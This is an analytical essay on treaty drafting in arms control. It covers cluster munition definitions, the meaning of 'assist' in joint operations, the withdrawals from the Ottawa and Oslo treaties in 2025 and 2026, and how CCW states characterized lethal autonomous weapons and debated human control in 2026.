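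The exception also states its aim, which is to "avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". Lawyers could argue that a weapon that meets all five conditions but often leaves duds is still banned, because it does not serve that aim. Canada's implementing act, as published by Justice Canada, omits the phrase and keeps only the conditions. A Canadian official therefore has a simpler rule to apply, but has no ground for banning a weapon that meets the conditions and still often leaves duds.

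### The rival protocol of 2011

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, which together held most of the world's cluster munitions, stayed out of the Oslo treaty. They worked on a milder agreement in the CCW. A 2010 draft (United Nations, 2010) began with nearly the same general definition as the Oslo treaty, including the 20-kilogram limit. It differed in its exemptions, which the drafters put in a technical annex.

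By the CCW's review conference in November 2011, the draft protocol distinguished cluster munitions mainly by production date. It would have banned those produced before 1980. Later ones would have needed a safeguard such as a self-destruct fuse, or a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent, but a state could have deferred this requirement for up to 12 years.

A production date is a very clear criterion. A cutoff at the start of 1980 bans bomblets made in December 1979 but allows identical ones made a month later. The date has little to do with harm to civilians, though, since newer bomblets also endanger them. It mostly separated old stocks that armies were ready to scrap from newer ones they wanted to keep.

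Supporters said the protocol would have removed many millions of munitions belonging to states that would never join the Oslo treaty. About fifty states, many of them Oslo parties, rejected it because it would have given legal cover to weapons the Oslo treaty had banned three years earlier. The CCW works by consensus, so their opposition ended the talks.

Later events support the opponents. Russia has fired Smerch rockets with cluster warheads at Ukrainian cities since 2022. The Smerch entered service in the late 1980s, so the production-date cutoff would not have covered it. If the protocol had taken effect in 2013, Russia could also have delayed complying with the safeguards rule until 2025. The 2011 definition was clear, but it would have constrained almost nothing in that war.

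### What "assist" covers

Both treaties forbid a party to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans, but neither defines "assist". Some cases are clear, such as selling someone a licence to make mines, but the word is hard to apply when a party fights alongside an ally that has not joined the treaty.

Suppose Northland has joined the Oslo treaty and fights beside Eastland, which uses cluster bombs. A Northland aircraft refuels an Eastland bomber. A Northland officer at the joint headquarters approves the bomber's target, and Northland trucks carry the bombs to the airfield. Then Northland's infantry come under fire and ask Eastland for air support, knowing that its planes carry cluster bombs.

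For landmines, governments handled such cases with interpretive statements. When Canada ratified the Ottawa treaty, it declared that its soldiers would not be assisting in a prohibited act merely by taking part in a United Nations operation in which another state used mines. The treaty is also ambiguous about moving mines across a party's territory. Under its definition, transfer "involves, in addition to the physical movement" of mines, the transfer of title and control. If transfer requires both movement and a change of title and control, the United States can ship its mines through Norway to a war, because it keeps title and control. If movement alone is enough, the shipment is illegal. Maslen and Herby noted that this disagreement was relevant to NATO discussions about the transit of American mines.

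Article 21 of the Oslo treaty was an attempt to settle the matter. Paragraph 3 allows parties, "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", to take part in military operations with states outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. Paragraph 4 still bars a party from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using the weapons itself, and from expressly requesting their use where it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions. Other paragraphs require parties to discourage their allies from using the weapons.

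On the narrow reading of "assist", Article 21 suspends the ban on assistance during joint operations. Its word "notwithstanding" applies to all of Article 1, including the assistance clause, and paragraph 4 does not list assistance among the acts that remain banned. Canada's act follows this reading closely. Canadian officers may direct operations in which an ally may use cluster munitions, may request their use when Canada does not control the choice of munitions, and may help to transport them. The act would allow most or all of what Northland did.

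Human Rights Watch reads Article 21 differently. In a statement published by Common Dreams (2009), it urged governments to treat the ban on assistance as broad and absolute. Its researcher Bonnie Docherty warned that otherwise a party could "load and prime the gun" as long as somebody else pulled the trigger. On this view, Article 21 protects soldiers whose mere participation in a joint operation might otherwise count as assistance, but it does not allow them to help with the banned act itself. Northland could refuel a bomber on an ordinary mission but could not transport cluster munitions for it.

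The word "notwithstanding" makes the narrow reading easier to defend from the text, though the duty to discourage use is hard to reconcile with directing it. The ambiguity was probably needed to keep NATO members in the treaty, since most of them expected to fight beside the United States. Parties also disagree about whether letting an ally store or move cluster munitions on their soil counts as assistance. Many hold that it does, while Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands have said that it does not.

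The war in Ukraine has tested this. In July 2024 the German broadcaster ARD reported that American cluster munitions stored at a US base in Germany had crossed the country on their way to Ukraine. The charity Humanity & Inclusion said that, if the report was accurate, this could amount to assistance. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria is a party to the convention, as Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) points out. Article 21 probably gives Bulgaria little protection, because it covers military cooperation and operations, and a private company's shipment is hard to describe as either.

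Even so, the undefined word has had some effect. In April 2025, the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) gave the ban on assistance in joint operations as one practical reason why cluster munitions had become a low priority for several armies. Allies that have to plan around each other's legal limits may find it simpler not to bring the weapon.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the Oslo treaty on 6 March 2025. According to the ICRC, no state had left a global humanitarian treaty before. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia then gave notice on 27 June that they would leave the Ottawa treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each exit took effect six months later, the last being Poland's on 20 February 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

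All five states border Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, and they cited its invasion of Ukraine rather than unclear definitions. Finland had ratified the Ottawa treaty only in 2012 (Delval and Rogers, 2026). It knew which weapons it had given up and wanted them back.

Another clear clause, on withdrawal, may have hastened the exits. At the expert meeting in Vienna in February 1997, some governments wanted no right of withdrawal, because a state might use it during a war, when keeping to the treaty mattered most. Under the compromise reached at Oslo, a state may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. A neighbour of Russia that fears an invasion therefore has a reason to leave before a war starts.

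President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on 29 June 2025 that Ukraine would withdraw from the Ottawa Convention, but under the treaty a withdrawal could not take effect during the war. In July Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation, citing the Vienna Convention. The Vienna Convention permits suspension if all parties consent or, in rare cases, after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee.

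Ukraine's argument is weak, because the Ottawa treaty's drafters did foresee war. The parties promised "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. At Oslo one state proposed an exception for national security in exceptional circumstances, and the others roundly rejected it. In December 2025 the parties affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* reports that Ukraine had not filed a formal notice of withdrawal by August 2026. It accuses Ukraine of the most serious violations in the treaty's history, but also says that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale.

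The parties' response shows that a clear rule does not guarantee harsh criticism. In their final report, the parties expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals, and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Some delegations sympathised with the departing states. The parties could say precisely what Ukraine had breached, but they had no means of stopping the breach, and perhaps little wish to do so.

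Vaguer wording might have kept all six states formally in compliance. If Oslo had accepted the national security exception, Finland could have laid mines on its border and remained a party, and Ukraine could have fought within the treaty's rules. But any other party that felt threatened could have used the exception too, and in practice that includes most armies that want mines. The treaty would have kept its members but lost much of its effect, and nobody could have counted the states using the exception, because they would not have had to announce a withdrawal.

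Clear wording makes it possible to count the weapons a treaty bans. The Ottawa treaty still had 162 parties in December 2026, and 94 countries had together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The Oslo treaty has 112 parties, and Handicap International reports no allegation that any party has used cluster munitions since states adopted the text in 2008. This record partly reflects which states joined, since most governments that expected to need the weapons never did. The treaties also offer little protection from anyone outside them. Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of that toll to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines.

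The United States is a rough comparison, because for years it stayed close to the Ottawa treaty's terms without joining. According to Abramson, it made no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and sent them abroad only in 2024, to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, replaced that policy with a memo that lets commanders use mines anywhere. Poland had to give the other parties six months' notice before it could do the same.

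## How 128 states agreed what a lethal autonomous weapon system is

The Ottawa and Oslo treaties ban weapons that armies already stockpiled. In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had to define weapons by a feature, autonomy, which many missiles and air-defence guns have had to some degree for decades. A broad definition would cover weapons that no army will give up, while a narrow one might cover no existing weapon. Any of the 128 parties could block a wording, and they agreed on one only in September 2026.

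### Twelve years of talks

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties told their chair in 2013 to convene an informal meeting of experts on "emerging technologies" in the area of these weapons. The experts first met in 2014, and a formal expert group took over in 2017. Their mandate named the weapons but did not describe them. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, noted that there was still no common understanding of what the talks covered.

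Lawyers outside the talks mostly agreed on the core of the definition. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) gives the predominant view that an autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage (attack) targets without further human input. The US Department of Defense uses a variant of this definition. The dispute in Geneva was about borderline cases, such as whether a missile that steers itself to a tank has "selected" the tank.

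In 2023 the parties told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted these elements in a document known as the rolling text and kept revising it. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries agreed. Because the group decides by consensus, the chair still had to find wording that the remaining states would not block. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March that the parties had until September to agree on a text, which would not be binding.

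### The draft and the adopted sentence

The sentence the states agreed on is in paragraph 25 of the GGE on LAWS report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Aurel Sari, who teaches international law at the University of Exeter, quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The table compares it with the rolling text that the group had provisionally accepted in December 2025.

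| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | "combination" of them "operating together" |
| What the system does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Death | Not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
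| The human | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

Three subparagraphs follow the main sentence. Subparagraph (a) deals with humans who choose targets in advance. Under subparagraph (b), a system that can kill still counts when somebody uses it only to injure people or damage objects. Subparagraph (c) allows the parties to change the characterization later.

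The last row of the table matters least. The United States suggested "human being", but the change is mostly stylistic because an operator is already a person under the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons (cited in Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Delegates fought much harder over the other rows and over subparagraph (a).

### Whether to add "identify"

The common definition uses two verbs, "select" and "engage". *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an earlier Lieber Institute post by Sari, reports that the drafters in Geneva added "identify", dropped it in May 2025 and restored it that December. The extra verb makes the category smaller, because the machine has to perform all three functions. Suppose Northland, from the invented rocket pact, buys a drone that hunts for rocket launchers, and an officer loads a picture of a launcher before take-off.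 Northland could say that a human had identified the target, so the drone was not autonomous. Delegates therefore also argued over whether to join the verbs with "and" or "or".

Sari proposed dropping "identify" and going back to two verbs, with "select" understood to include identification, so that a token human contribution could not take a weapon out of the definition. He argued that armies identify and select targets in stages, with humans and machines sharing the work. People choose the category of target, build the profile that the weapon will look for and decide how close a match must be. After launch, the weapon still has to determine whether the vehicle in front of it is a rocket launcher or a civilian van.

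The group kept all three verbs and joined them with "and". Subparagraph (a) removes most of the danger. Under it, a system is not excluded from the definition just because a human determines a set of potential targets or their characteristics, so Northland's drone still counts as autonomous despite the officer's picture.

### What "lethal" means

The word "lethal" was in the group's name and mandate, and several states wanted it to have some effect. Others thought it did not belong in a description of weapons. Panama pointed out that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death, and asked about a civilian who loses a limb in an attack but survives.

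The last session opened on 31 August 2026, and that afternoon the chair added "with lethal force" to the main sentence, as South Korea and the United States had proposed. Panama asked what the phrase meant. According to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair answered that he needed the words to get consensus. He asked delegates only whether they could live with the text, not whether they agreed with it. Cuba, Austria, Nigeria and Peru also objected. Switzerland suggested "force" and Brazil "physical force", and the chair invited everyone to continue the discussion informally.

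Ukraine's delegate argued that no definition was needed, because the law of war intentionally leaves even basic notions such as "violence" undefined and people apply them case by case with common sense. Few delegates defend constructive ambiguity so openly. The argument works better for a judge reviewing an attack than for an official who must decide, before buying a weapon, whether special rules apply to it.

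Russia preferred to speak of lethal consequences. The chair resisted this because nobody knows a weapon's consequences until someone has used it. The adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", is still closer to Russia's idea than to the chair's. On its own, it would make a drone a lethal autonomous weapon system only after it had killed someone. The words "is capable of" prevent this, and under subparagraph (b) a drone still counts when it destroys an empty truck.

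The loss-of-life phrase therefore excludes few weapons. It leaves out a device that only jams radios, and probably an interceptor that catches other drones in a net, but almost anything that carries explosives can kill. The states that wanted the main sentence to mention death got that wording, and the definition still covers nearly all the weapons their opponents wanted to include.

### Who chooses the target

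Subparagraph (a) also exempts a system from the category when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair added "specific" before "group" to tighten the exemption. Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to pick every target in the group. The chair replied that "group" would then add nothing. Mexico agreed and proposed keeping only "specific target or targets".

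Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland worried instead that the longer a weapon waits in the field, the less reliable the human's original judgement about the target becomes. In response, the chair proposed an extra condition for the exemption, that humans also determine "the moment of engagement". Pakistan called it the most important improvement in the text. Turkey objected that the exemption would then have two conditions instead of one, which would bring loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and many missiles under the definition. Singapore added that nobody who fires a torpedo at a moving ship can say exactly when it will hit.

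The United Kingdom proposed "circumstances of engagement", and Brazil, which had raised the point, also preferred this wording. The United States suggested "the timing of the attack". India asked where the British phrase came from and what it would mean to "determine" circumstances. India thought limits on time and area belonged in the rules on using the weapons, not in the description of them. This is a fair drafting point, but a weapon outside the description would escape those rules altogether.

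### Capability or design purpose

The most consequential dispute was over whether the definition should depend on what a weapon can do or what it is designed to do. India had proposed replacing "can" with "designed to". China went further and proposed covering only systems designed primarily to kill people. Its delegate gave the example of a device that marks or lights up battlefield targets. Such a device might hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances, and rules meant for highly lethal weapons would then apply to it.

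The chair replied by citing the 88-millimetre gun, an anti-aircraft weapon that proved extremely effective against tanks. He argued that armies often use weapons for purposes their designers did not intend, and that intentions are not always clear. Ireland and Mexico thought a design test would exclude dangerous systems from the definition.

China had proposed the word "primarily", which the Ottawa drafters deleted in 1997, and it would have opened a similar loophole. The maker of a drone that hunts tanks could have claimed that it was meant to destroy the tank and that killing the crew was incidental.

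The Chemical Weapons Convention does use a purpose test, but that test protects legitimate users of toxic chemicals, and the quantities held give inspectors some evidence of intent. A tank-hunting drone has no civilian users to protect, and the number of drones does not show whom their designers meant them to kill.

The definition nearly lost its reference to capability by accident. In the chair's afternoon draft of 31 August, the components "operate together to" identify, select and engage a target, without the word "can". Ireland warned that this could be read as a reference to design and intent. Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Pakistan also asked for "can" back, a rare point of agreement between Russia and the United States. India had welcomed the omission because it seemed to bridge the views of states that wanted "designed to" and states that wanted "can". The final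 wording, "is capable of", is harder to read as a reference to design.

One drawback of a capability test is that it covers weapons whose owners never intend to use the capability. Another is that a software update may change overnight whether a weapon meets the test, and capability thresholds for AI models have the same problem.

### The statements of 4 September

On the last evening, before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair put his understandings of it on record in a formal session. According to the UN transcript, he explained that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. Neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function determines whether paragraph 25 covers it. The group had considered proposals to use such criteria and had not adopted them.

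He also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people behind the attack have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the system only a category, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the exemption does not apply.

The chair then invited comments, and only Turkey spoke. Its delegate said he would not discuss paragraph 25 but wanted to put Turkey's understanding of it on record. Turkey regarded the characterization as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. It would join the consensus provided the elements created no new legal obligations. Turkey understood "must" in the text to restate duties each state already has, so the word could not bind it to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war that Turkey never joined. It also repeated its view that the group's work should not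 become a step towards a binding instrument. The chair agreed to put the statement in the record.

Turkey's interpretive statement limits what Turkey accepted, while the chair's describes what everyone supposedly accepted. China did not contest the chair's account that evening, so it would now find it awkward to argue that paragraph 25 covers only weapons designed to kill people. It could still do so. Nobody contested Australia's account of the landmine ban at Oslo in 1997 either, and Britain, France, Denmark and Japan later read the treaty differently. The Geneva report is also not a treaty. If its wording ends up in one, the chair's remarks will be part of the negotiating record, which interpreters may use only as a secondary aid.

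After Turkey's statement, the chair stopped the clock so that the session would formally still be on Friday, 4 September. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that the parties agreed overnight, and AFP dated the agreement to Saturday.

### Three weapons

Suppose a Northland pilot sees a tank, locks a fire-and-forget missile onto it and turns away while the missile steers itself. The missile is not a lethal autonomous weapon system, because the pilot determined the specific target. If the pilot picks out a column of six tanks and fires four missiles that select which tank each one hits, the chair's explanation suggests that these missiles are not lethal autonomous weapon systems either, since the column is a particular formation. But if the pilot fires them into a valley to hit any tank they find, they are lethal autonomous weapon systems, because "any tank" is a category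 of target.

This is hard to reconcile with the rule that capability decides. The missiles had the same capabilities in all three attacks, and only the pilot's choice differed. Some real weapons offer such a choice. According to the Lieber Institute post, the Israeli SPICE-250 glide bomb learns what types of target look like and matches them against what its seeker detects, and its user decides whether it may go on to a secondary target. Lawyers who review a weapon before an army buys it cannot know how a pilot will use it. The sensible reading is that they should treat it as an autonomous weapon from the start, and that the exemption applies only to particular attacks. Paragraph 25 leaves room for the opposite argument, that a weapon is exempt as long as its owner promises to designate every target.

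An air-defence system in automatic mode detects incoming aircraft and missiles, decides which are hostile and fires. Czechia asked the group not to cover such systems automatically, because they protect civilians and their operators have only seconds to react. The adopted wording covers any such system that can shoot down a crewed aircraft, because its operators have set only a category of targets. It is covered even though its purpose is defensive, and probably even if the operators normally approve each shot, as long as it can fire without them. A system that can hit only unmanned rockets is harder to classify, because its falling debris might kill someone and the parties have not settled whether that counts as engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

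Owners of air-defence systems have less to fear from inclusion than it may seem, because the elements do not ban lethal autonomous weapon systems as such. The December draft prohibited the use of those that cannot comply with the law of war and asked for testing, training and human judgement over the rest. It also left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" at a later date, which Czechia could ask for. France pointed out to states that wanted a broad text that a weapon outside the characterization is still subject to the law of war.

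The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is the clearest case of a weapon that meets every part of the description. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives at a radar that matches. People wrote the library, but the weapon finds the particular radar, and the strike may kill the people operating it.

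A different loitering munition might send video to an operator, who picks out one truck. This looks exempt, but the operator might pick the truck at noon and the munition might strike at four, when the truck is parked outside a school. Brazil was worried about cases like this. The understandings that the chair recorded on the last evening cover who determines the targets, but not how long that choice remains valid.

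### A network of sensors

Sari's main criticism of the final text concerns weapons whose parts are spread over a network. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a plan for many crewed and uncrewed aircraft to share the work of observing, deciding and attacking over a constantly changing network.

Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk! explains that this limited the system to parts the weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon. The new words, "operating together", could include the station. In a network, the sensor that spots a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon system.

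Suppose that Northland links four sensors, two computers and four missile batteries, and that any sensor can feed any battery through either computer. There are then 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 possible chains, and adding one more sensor makes 40. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party to review whether a new weapon is lawful. Northland's lawyers would have to decide whether they have one weapon to review, or 32, or a new one each time Northland adds a sensor.

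Sari adds that the capability test makes this worse. He argues that the characterization, read literally, may cover a sensor or computer that is not a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack, and he doubts that the parties intended this. His literal reading seems too broad, because the combination as a whole must have the capability and its parts must be operating together. A coastguard radar that could be connected to a missile battery, but never has been, is not operating with the battery. Once someone connects it, however, his objection applies.

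The chair told delegates that "operate together" meant the same as "functionally integrated" but avoided a term that people understood differently. The discussion on 31 August suggests that delegates understood the new words differently too. Brazil and Pakistan accepted them because they would include systems spread over separate units, while Bangladesh feared that they would create uncertainty about those systems. The United Arab Emirates found the old term more precise. Australia understood that the old text was not meant to capture software that only supplies information to a weapon, and asked only for clarity on that point. "Operate together" can thus be read to cover only the parts that a weapon needs, or everything that contributes to an attack.

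### Whether a looser text was good enough

Sari calls the characterization a mixed success and expects its open questions to return in any future negotiations. The subtitle of his post asks whether the parties have reached "Consensus Without Agreement". They probably have on networks, but they agreed more on capability and categories of targets than the subtitle suggests, since the chair stated both points plainly and invited objections.

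Ireland had answered this kind of criticism in advance. On 31 August, its delegate argued that trying to agree on a watertight characterization before negotiations start is futile, that the group had no time to look for such wording, and that it might not exist. The same day, Ireland also objected to the exemption in subparagraph (a) and to "designed to". It wanted to close the loopholes it could see and leave the rest to negotiators. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly found that the group's report did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to start negotiations.

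The Ottawa treaty offers some support for this, since "primarily" appeared in its first draft and was removed from the second a few months later. But Austria was drafting for a group of willing states that could vote. The CCW works by consensus, so a state that benefits from a loose phrase can block its repair. The November conference described in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) kept the work in that forum. The consensus rule also makes it hard for China to insert its design test, unless China makes the test a condition of accepting any treaty.

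## Human control and the open legal form of an autonomous weapons agreement

The September 2026 characterization describes which weapons the Geneva rules cover, but it does not settle what a commander must do before using one or whether the rules will be legally binding. Nearly every government says that humans must keep control of the weapon, but governments disagree about what control involves. In 2023 and again in November 2026, the parties postponed deciding whether the rules will be binding.

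### Four wordings and one mission

Suppose a colonel in Northland, from the invented rocket pact, wants to destroy launchers that Southland has hidden in a valley. Nobody at her headquarters knows where in the valley the launchers are. She sends twenty armed drones to fly over it for six hours, compare what they see with stored images of launchers, and strike whatever matches. The drones fall under the characterization because she has given them only a category of target.

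The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, but it has no agreed definition. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) explains it as a requirement that people keep sufficient oversight, judgment and accountability, particularly over choosing and attacking targets. The coalition Stop Killer Robots adds that users must adequately understand a system's effects in the setting where they use it. On that view the colonel might send the drones if she knew how often they mistake a fuel truck for a launcher. At the last session of the expert group, Bangladesh's delegate took a stricter view and wanted human control to extend to the specific targets, not only their category (United Nations transcript, 31 August 2026). The colonel would then have to find the launchers before sending the drones, although she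 wanted the drones to find them.

The phrase "meaningful human control" is vague because it has borderline cases. An officer who watches a video feed and approves each strike has meaningful control, and one who releases drones over a city for a month does not. The six-hour mission is somewhere between them.

The United States has long preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from a 2012 Pentagon directive. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment, and American officials decide what level is appropriate. This standard is easier to meet than a requirement of human control. The colonel exercises judgment when she decides that the drones suit the task and that few civilians live in the valley, even if she cannot influence the drones after launch. But the 2023 revision also required weapons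 to finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or ask for instructions.

The December 2025 draft joined the two phrases as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On its own this is vaguer than either, since the right amount now varies with the circumstances. But the GGE on LAWS followed it with five measures that states should take, and these would have given the colonel a list to work through:

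- She acts within a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- She limits the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The drones cannot significantly change their mission parameters without human intervention.
- She can deactivate them in time, or they destroy or disable themselves.
- They stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

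A commander could meet the list by restricting drones to attacking launchers in one valley, for six hours and up to twenty attacks, and by keeping a signal to recall them. She would not have to see a launcher before a drone struck it. The list sets no numerical limits, so six weeks and a whole province would also comply. It still turned the abstract standard of human control into steps that a military lawyer could check, much as the chemical schedules do for the purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

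Much of the report's detail was missing when delegates discussed it at a preparatory meeting a week after the group adopted it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the chair and the United States both spoke of "control and human judgment", omitting "context-appropriate" and applying "human" only to "judgment". A lawyer could argue from this word order that software may exercise the control as long as a person exercises the judgment, although Italy still described both as human, exercised "directly or indirectly".

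Human Rights Watch credits the final text with affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and lists what Russia, the United States and others had removed or narrowed. The text no longer refers to ethical considerations, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The last four matter to the colonel, who can hardly judge an attack if she cannot predict what her drones will do. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair acknowledged that some delegations thought terms in one paragraph had no shared interpretation under the law of war, and he added an explanation to try to save the paragraph. Panama later regretted that the report lacked guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice.

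Turkey then narrowed its own commitment further. In its statement of 4 September, reproduced in the United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood the references to control and human judgment as setting no new legal standard. On its reading, they did not require constant direct control at every phase, and weapons could act on their own within parameters that a human had authorized earlier. This would permit the colonel's mission even if she lost contact with the drones at take-off.

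If Turkey is right, the colonel must do only what the law of war already required of her: distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. The text would still be useful as a common interpretation of that law. A government that sent out weapons with no human judgment behind them would find it harder to claim that it had complied, because 128 states had linked human judgment to compliance. But the dispute has always been about how much judgment is enough, and the December draft gave the colonel more guidance on that.

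### Who decides how much control is enough

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that human control is an important element of compliance, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" themselves. He saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and thought the weapons could reduce harm in war. Under this approach, if Southland complained about the six-hour mission, Northland could reply that it had used its own form of control, and Southland could not take the complaint further.

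Austria wants to prevent this. It told the same meeting that humans must always remain in control, and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". It did not define control, but wanted negotiators to do so in a new protocol. The United States welcomed the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance. It wanted the group to keep clarifying how existing law applies, and it wanted states to voluntarily share information about their practice.

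The Red Cross relies more on specific restrictions than on the general phrase. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that resembles the Ottawa treaty's definition of a mine. It would also limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because the status of other objects can change. A civilian bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target, but by the afternoon, when a weapon detects it, it may be taking civilians home.

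Under these rules the colonel's drones could hunt launchers, but not the crews or a farm truck that had carried rockets the day before. She could apply both rules without knowing what "meaningful" means. They would also restrict armies more than any of the general phrases would, which is probably why they have fared badly in negotiations that require consensus. Earlier drafts included the restriction to military objectives by nature, but the chair's July draft left it out.

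### China's unacceptable weapon

China would ban only a class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, though its delegates' insistence that autonomous weapons stay "always under human control" sounds close to Austria's position. China described this class by five traits in a 2022 working paper. As the Lieber Institute summarizes them, the weapon is lethal, fully autonomous so that nobody can intervene, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate in its effects, and able to evolve in ways that nobody controls.

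The ban covers only weapons that have all five traits. The colonel's drones have the first, but she can recall them, they look only for launchers, and they do not learn in flight. Even a drone that learned in flight and that nobody could recall would fall outside the ban if it could tell a launcher from a bus. A manufacturer could take a weapon with all five traits out of the banned class by adding an off switch.

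The ban also seems to add nothing to existing law. The law of war already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so any weapon that meets China's fourth condition is probably unlawful whether or not it meets the other four. Requiring any one condition instead of all five would make the ban too broad, because the first condition, lethality, would then ban rifles. A useful ban would need to combine some of the conditions but not all of them, for example by covering lethal weapons that nobody can stop after launch.

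In China's defense, its proposal also covers the autonomous weapons it would not ban, which would need "appropriate" human involvement. Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, writing for the Lieber Institute, interprets this as closer to supervision, where a person watches and can step in, than to approval of each strike. Supervision is a real constraint if the person has time to act. But China would judge for itself what is appropriate, and it reveals very little about how it reviews new weapons. Mako notes that other major powers share little about their reviews either.

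### "Without prejudging its nature"

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked the expert group for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", in a mandate that the United Nations (2025) reproduces. An "instrument" could be a protocol that binds the states that join it, a political declaration or a set of voluntary guidelines. Because the added phrase explicitly leaves that choice open, it avoids the usual danger of constructive ambiguity, which is that two governments believe they have agreed to different things.

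The phrase let Russia discuss the content of rules without conceding that there should be a treaty, and let Austria draft something that could become one. On 3 September, Portugal's delegate argued that the group could be more flexible because it was not negotiating a treaty or developing new law. France also reminded colleagues that the text was not a treaty. That made the text easier to accept, but a state that accepts a paragraph because it binds nobody may withdraw its support when someone proposes to make it binding.

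The undecided legal form also affected the content. The December draft included the rule that "States shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty. The chair thought "should" would weaken duties that states already have. He found no verb that suited an instrument of undecided legal status, so he deleted the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. The adopted elements therefore lack a rule that would have applied from manufacture onward, years before a weapon's use.

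### The vote nobody could hold

By the time the review conference opened in November 2026, most parties wanted to negotiate. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that were ready to do so. By early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 of the 128 parties (55 per cent).

In November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. But the resolution, as Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes it, only urged the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". More than half of the states that voted for it had not said they were ready to start negotiating.

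Seventy parties would also have fallen short under the default rule for treaty conferences, which requires two-thirds of those voting, or 86 if all 128 parties voted. They might have been enough to force a conference, though. Article 8 of the CCW allows any party to propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a conference on it if a majority of the parties agrees. Panama suggested in September that the parties explore this route. But such a conference adopts protocols in the same way that delegates adopted the original convention in 1980, which was without a vote, so the argument over consensus would probably resume there.

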